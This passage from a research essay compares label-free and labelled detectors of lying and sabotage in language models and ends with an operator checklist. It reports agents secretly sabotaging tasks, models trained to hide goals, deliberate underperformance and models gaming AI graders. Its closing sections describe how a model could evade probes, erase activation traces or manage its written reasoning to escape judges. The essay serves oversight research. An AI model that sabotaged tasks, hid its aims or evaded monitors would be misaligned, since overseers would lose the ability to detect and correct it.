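Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they combined many probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. They used either random directions or the main directions of variation in the activations, up to 256 at a time, and weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the others. Second, they added labels from the easy number comparisons. In one version, the probe's loss combined a label-free term for the hard examples with a supervised term for the easy ones. In another, probes that did well on the easy examples got more weight in the combination. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on number comparisons got about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

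Only combinations of the main directions avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR, but they still tracked toxicity on the news comments. No combination solved all three problems. The study did not cover fine-tuned detectors, so it is unknown how well internal coherence maximization would do with fine-tuning on the same data.

### Using easy labels for hard cases

Easy-to-hard generalization is most attractive when people cannot label the real task reliably. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note that even people with or studying for doctorates can get up to 40% of some hard physics questions wrong. They trained language models on easy questions, such as those from secondary school, and tested them on hard ones, such as those from university. Training on easy labels usually achieved 70% to 100% of the improvement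 that came from training on hard labels. Easy labels could also produce better results than hard labels when the hard labels were more expensive or contained more mistakes.

A harder test is whether labels on easy questions still help when the model's own answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

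Logistic regression with labels recovered 75% of the gap between a floor AUROC of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, reaching about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when it trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on everything, including Bob's. Choosing trustworthy training examples therefore added more (39 points) than labelling them (21 points). An operator with few labels may still gain a lot by removing doubtful material from the training data.

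Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked questions by how thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank at more distant levels, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training.

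The two studies define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found to be poorly related to difficulty for models. Many of the "hard" questions in Hase and colleagues' study may therefore have been easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models, with at most 14 billion parameters, compared with about 70 billion in Hase and colleagues' main experiments.

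How hard an example is for people determines whether they can label it, but how hard it is for the model seems to affect how far the training generalizes. An operator can't assume that simple examples will be enough, and should include the hardest ones that people can still label reliably.

### Labelled detectors and labellers can be wrong too

Labels do not guarantee that a detector learns the right feature. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested probes from earlier work, most of them trained on constructed labels, on simple sums where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and a wrong answer followed it. For example, if the instruction asked for square brackets, the correct answer appeared in round ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. They had apparently learned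 to recognise instruction-following, which went along with honesty in their training data. The remaining probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on this test but 0.00 on another.

More labels of the same kind would not have helped. The probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, had the lowest score. The researchers trained a new probe that included questions on which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, and it scored 1.00. This was expected, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which the model played characters such as a flat-earther. The new probe scored 0.98 on that test, and the earlier ones scored at most 0.90.

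Other supervised probes fail in similar ways. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes on a model's early layers that classified simple statements almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every negated statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on several kinds of truth missed lies told to please the user until the training data included such lies.

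Canavan and colleagues' shell commands contain a possible shortcut of this kind. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.58 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.79 without any ability to identify malware. A supervised probe trained on these labels could exploit that difference and still score well on test data from the same source.

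Human labels can be consistently wrong. Wen and colleagues asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels contained no contradictions, but only 60% were correct, compared with 80% for internal coherence maximization. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the example of two annotators judging the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One correctly marks it true and the other marks it false. Each gives the same answer again when asked a second time, so repeating the question shows that both are consistent but not which one is right.

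Annotators may share the model's misconceptions, many of which it learned from human-written text. Their labels would then match the detector's errors, and every measure of accuracy based on those labels would be too high. Annotators therefore need to check factual claims against sources instead of relying on memory.

### A checklist before relying on a detector

A good benchmark score is weak evidence that a label-free method will work on an operator's own traffic, where the salient features and the share of faults may differ. The following checks need few labels, and most are just as useful for a supervised detector.

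1. Read the disagreements. Train the detector from several random starting points, reword the prompt, and compare the results with a detector of a different type, such as a prompted judge. Then read about 50 outputs on which they disagree and look for what the flagged ones have in common, such as length, topic or speaker. Agreement is less informative. Farquhar and colleagues found that two label-free methods with very different designs made similar predictions, and both followed Alice's stated opinion.

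2. Plant known cases. Add outputs that are certainly faulty, certainly sound or impossible to judge, and check that their scores are high, low and middling. Include pairs that differ only in a suspected cue, such as a professor's endorsement. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, compares how often a classifier predicts a label when a cue is present but the label is wrong, and when the cue is absent. Suppose a detector flags 30 of 100 long sequences that are safe and 10 of 100 short ones that are safe. The difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so the detector is probably responding to length or something related to it.

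3. Vary the class balance. Train the detector with faults making up half, a tenth and a hundredth of the examples, using constructed faults if there are too few real ones. Test each version on the same planted cases. If the scores change greatly, the detector's performance depends on a fault rate that the operator may not know. Constructed faults can have a style of their own, so a good result is less reassuring than a bad one is worrying.

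4. Label a small random sample. This is the only check here that estimates performance on ordinary traffic, although a few hundred labels may contain no examples of a rare fault. It can also catch confident mistakes, which uncertainty sampling passes over. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, give the example of a water bird photographed on land, which a classifier may confidently get wrong if it has learned to rely on the background.

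5. Label a sample of the highest scores. If the detector has found political leaning instead of falsehood, reading 100 of its most confident flags should make that plain. At the prices in the earlier cost example, labelling 100 random outputs and 100 high-scoring ones would cost about $160, plus $1,500 if the operator has no guidelines yet. For missed faults that are too rare to appear in a random sample, planted cases are the best remaining test.

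6. Test the labellers as well. Mix examples with known answers into their work without marking them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this in an audit of image labels, and the annotator accepted 29% of the known wrong labels as correct. If people miss 29% of faults and raise no false alarms, a measured fault rate of 10% implies a true rate of 0.10 / (1 − 0.29) = 14%. That audit had only 14 usable wrong labels among its controls, so its correction is rough, and an operator should plant more.

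The fourth and fifth checks are impossible for some faults. Canavan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could correctly label a random sample of that behaviour, and a detector's failure might go unnoticed until serious harm had occurred. The operator would have to rely on planted cases and on labels from easier versions of the problem, without knowing how well either represents the real problem.

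## Whether the gap shrinks as models become more capable

An operator who buys labels this year may run a different model next year, so it matters how the value of labels changes as models improve. The answer depends on how the operator measures that value. Suppose a label-free detector is right on 80% of examples. The same kind of detector would reach 90% if trained on correct ("gold") labels, but only 70% if trained on labels from people who find the task hard. The gap to gold labels is then 10 points, but the gap to human labels is −10 points, so buying the human labels would make the detector worse. The number of labels needed can change independently of both gaps. A strong model may need only 20 examples to reach the score that a weaker one reaches with 2,000.

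A model's size is only a rough guide to its capability. Cooney and colleagues use an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Llama 3.3 70B scores 14. The newer Qwen3.5-4B scores 27 with about a seventeenth as many parameters.

### The gap to gold labels

Wen and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama on TruthfulQA. Internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another, did moderately worse than gold labels on the 8-billion-parameter model and about as well on the 70-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, it was already within about a point of gold labels on the smaller model. Size may have mattered more on TruthfulQA because recognising a common misconception takes knowledge that a small model may lack. But two sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend, and there was still a gap on a more capable model, Claude 4 Sonnet,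 where the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate than the unsupervised one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the label-free self-report logit with the labelled axial probe on more model sizes, using the test where a hint makes a model abandon its consistent answer. Both methods scored near the maximum on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but the probe scored higher on the 2-billion-parameter version. The probe also scored higher on Nemotron-3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token, so the size at which the logit matches the probe differs between model families.

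The gap did not close on transcripts of AI agents, some of which were secretly sabotaging their task. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than the logit did on the largest model of each of three families. The agent can also judge its own transcript without labels, by rating how suspicious each step is. The table compares this self-judge with one of the labelled probes on BashArena.

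| Agent | Self-judge AUROC | Probe AUROC | Self-judge recall | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.957 | 0.980 | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.866 | 0.972 | 0% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

Nemotron's recall of zero is partly an artifact of the 1% limit on false alarms. It gave the maximum suspicion score to 1.03% of sound steps, so any threshold that flagged anything would have exceeded that limit. The gaps for the other two agents, 31 and 16 points of recall, are fairer measures.

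The labelled probes did not keep improving with size either. On SHADE-Arena, the other set of agent tasks, the best of four probes caught 14% of the steps after sabotage began for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen, 46% for the 9-billion, 75% for the 27-billion, and 75% and 73% for the two larger versions. Each model produced its own transcripts, so the larger models' sabotage may have been harder to spot.

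### Calculating the gap for each model

In the widest comparison, Cooney and colleagues ran four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all four worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's score on the capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

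These correlations show that detectors are improving, but they don't measure the gap between them. Suppose a label-free detector scores 60%, 65% and 70% on three increasingly capable models, while a trained one scores 70%, 80% and 90%. Both have a rank correlation of 1 with capability, yet the gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

To find out whether a gap is closing, a reader should subtract before looking for a trend. For each model m,

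gap(m) = trained score(m) − label-free score(m),

with both scores on the same examples and the same measure. The reader can then compare the gap with capability. It is best to choose the two detectors in advance, because picking the best of several trained detectors for each model inflates the gap.

Cooney and colleagues publish the scores needed for this comparison. The label-free detector is the GPT-5.5 Pro judge, which reads a model's reasoning if there is any, and the trained detector is the instructed-lying probe. The table shows each detector's average balanced accuracy, in per cent, for each group of models.

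| Models | Judge | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that do not reason in writing before answering | 57.3 | 79.7 | +22.3 |
| 14 less capable reasoning models | 91.6 | 80.6 | −11.0 |
| 14 more capable reasoning models | 95.9 | 88.5 | −7.4 |

The largest difference is between models that reason in writing and models that don't. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models produce no written reasoning for the judge to read, and it does little better than guessing on them. When they are grouped with the other less capable models, the judge's average lead over the probe appears to grow with capability, from 5 points to 7. Among the reasoning models alone, the lead shrinks from 11 points to 7 because the probe improves more than the judge. That change is about 1.8 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

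Results for individual models vary too much for an operator to rely on the trend. Kimi K2.6 has the highest score on the index, but the probe reached only 84% on it, compared with 95% on the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. An operator who changes models should therefore run both detectors on the new model.

Newer models also seem to describe themselves more accurately, which should help label-free methods that ask the model about its own behaviour. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that it had not been trained to have, and it falsely confessed to each one on 7 or 8 of 40 questions. Two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models confessed at most once per behaviour. But this accuracy does not follow the index closely. On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, Gemma 3 27B made no false confessions and Llama made three, although Gemma scores 10 on the index and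 Llama scores 14.

### When people know less than the model, and when they know more

People's labels can be worse than the model's own. In one test, Wen and colleagues had annotators and a model pick which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time, while internal coherence maximization, a label-free method, reached about 80%, the same as using gold labels. The annotators also labelled 48 training pairs, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct. A model given them as examples did much worse than one given gold labels, and so also worse than the label-free method.

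The gold labels in this test came from what the bloggers reported about themselves. Where such records exist, an operator should collect them instead of paying people to guess. For a fault such as a false date, the equivalent is paying someone to look up the source.

Experienced people still judge research proposals better than models do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested 19 models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, counting a choice as correct if it matched an experienced researcher's preference. They estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, roughly 40% to 60%.

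Baig and colleagues found that newer models had not closed this gap. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were among the latest models they tested, and neither did clearly better than guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved consistently with effort.

The models' prompts may explain part of the deficit. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared one, but there were only 18 such pairs. Adding labelled examples to the prompt helped only some models. Some models used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, which would not help them judge proposals in general.

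At the stated pace, producing good labels for this task took researchers about 90 hours of rating and discussion, or roughly an hour for each pair of proposals in the benchmark. In their first ratings, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so single, quick votes would have been little better than coin tosses as labels. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the benchmark's developers kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The developers also required a clear difference in score between the two proposals, so the 77% applies to the easier cases.

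Even the final labels are opinions about the proposals and don't measure whether the research would have succeeded. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their first ratings. One reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test is therefore good evidence that models do not yet predict experts' preferences and weaker evidence that they are worse judges of research.

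Models may also improve faster at producing work than at judging it. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a new paper and each proposed five inexpensive experiments. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met the study's standard, compared with one in five from the two smaller ones. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. Language models audited these results, so the results are only as reliable as AI judges are on this task.

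For toxicity, the gap to human labels cannot become negative in the same way. If a platform defines toxicity as what its moderators would remove, a model can predict their decisions more reliably than any one moderator, but it cannot be more accurate than the moderators as a group. People still have to set the rule, though a more capable model needs fewer examples to learn it.

### How many labels a stronger model needs

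Mallen and Belrose measured the number of labels needed on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. They fine-tuned three models on different mixtures of good labels and weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's existing ability to answer the questions, but the same numbers brought out most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

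Comparing the two Llama models with each other is fairer than comparing them with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini kept its original output layer, while the Llama models had to learn a new one from random weights. OpenAI's service may also include its own optimisations, and GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may have made exam questions especially easy for it. Mallen and Belrose call their results weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels.

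Needing fewer labels to reach a given score does not mean that a trained detector overtakes a label-free one sooner, because the label-free score may rise too. Take a detector whose error after n labels is a + b/√n, and a label-free method with error u. The break-even label count is

n = (b / (u − a))².

In the earlier example, a was 8%, b was 1.2 and u was 12%, so the break-even count was 900 labels. Suppose a more capable model learns twice as efficiently, so that b falls to 0.6 and the break-even count falls to 225. If the label-free error also falls, from 12% to 9%, the count rises to 3,600, and no number of labels can improve on the label-free method by more than one percentage point.

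Stronger models may also reduce the number of labels needed for tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three wordings of the question they add to an agent's transcript. On SHADE-Arena, the wording changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen, but by at most 0.06 on the larger ones. An operator with a large model would therefore lose little by choosing a wording without labels, at least on similar tasks. But on BashArena, the wording changed one probe's AUROC by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3.

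Stronger models do not reduce the number of test labels needed, and may increase it. The larger Qwen3.5 models, for example, produced fewer politically motivated falsehoods. When a fault becomes half as common, a random sample has to be twice as large to contain the same number of examples.

### Why the trend could stop or reverse

The evidence on deception comes mostly from models that were told to lie. All 31 models in the comparison by Cooney and colleagues lied because of a prompt, and the agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena sabotaged their tasks because they were instructed to. Detectors other than the judge did much worse on models trained to hide a goal than on prompted lies. These trained models were all built on two closely related 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, so it is unknown whether trained lies are easier or harder to detect in stronger models.

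A more capable model might also learn to hide its lies better, but neither study trained a model to evade its detectors. If a model learned to deny a lie in exactly the way it affirms a truth, the self-report logit would stop working. A labelled probe might still work if some other trace of the lie remained in the activations, and the gap would then widen. But the model could learn to remove that trace too, and labels collected earlier would then be little help.

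The judge's strong results depend on the models writing down their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues did not tell the models to hide anything in that reasoning, and they warn that capable models may become better at controlling it. Hollinsworth and colleagues note several cases in which developers accidentally trained models in ways that put pressure on their written reasoning, and that models can do more and more without it. On the three models without written reasoning, the judge's balanced accuracy averaged 57%, 22 points below the labelled probe. This gives a rough idea of what a judge could achieve if written reasoning were no longer available or informative.

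The gap can also seem to close because the benchmark has become too easy. On Kimi K3, the AUROCs of the self-judge and the probe differ by only 0.013, but the probe's recall is 16 points higher. Concluding that labels no longer help therefore requires checking recall at a strict threshold as well as AUROC.

Mistakes in the gold labels also make the measured gap smaller. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model to check Llama's answers in one part of Liars' Bench, where a model under pressure gives wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checker disputed 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If all the disputed labels were wrong, and the detectors' mistakes were unrelated to the labelling errors, every measured gap in balanced accuracy would be 1 − 0.34 − 0.13 = 53% of its true size. A real lead of 10 points would be measured as 5.3. The checker was probably wrong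 in some cases, so the gap is likely to shrink by less than this.

AI-judge labels may become less reliable as models learn what judges reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what its users want. This is one commentator's assessment, not a measurement. If it is right, a detector trained on an AI judge's verdicts could become worse at catching a more capable model's faults while still agreeing with the judge. An operator would need human labels on the new model's outputs to notice the decline.
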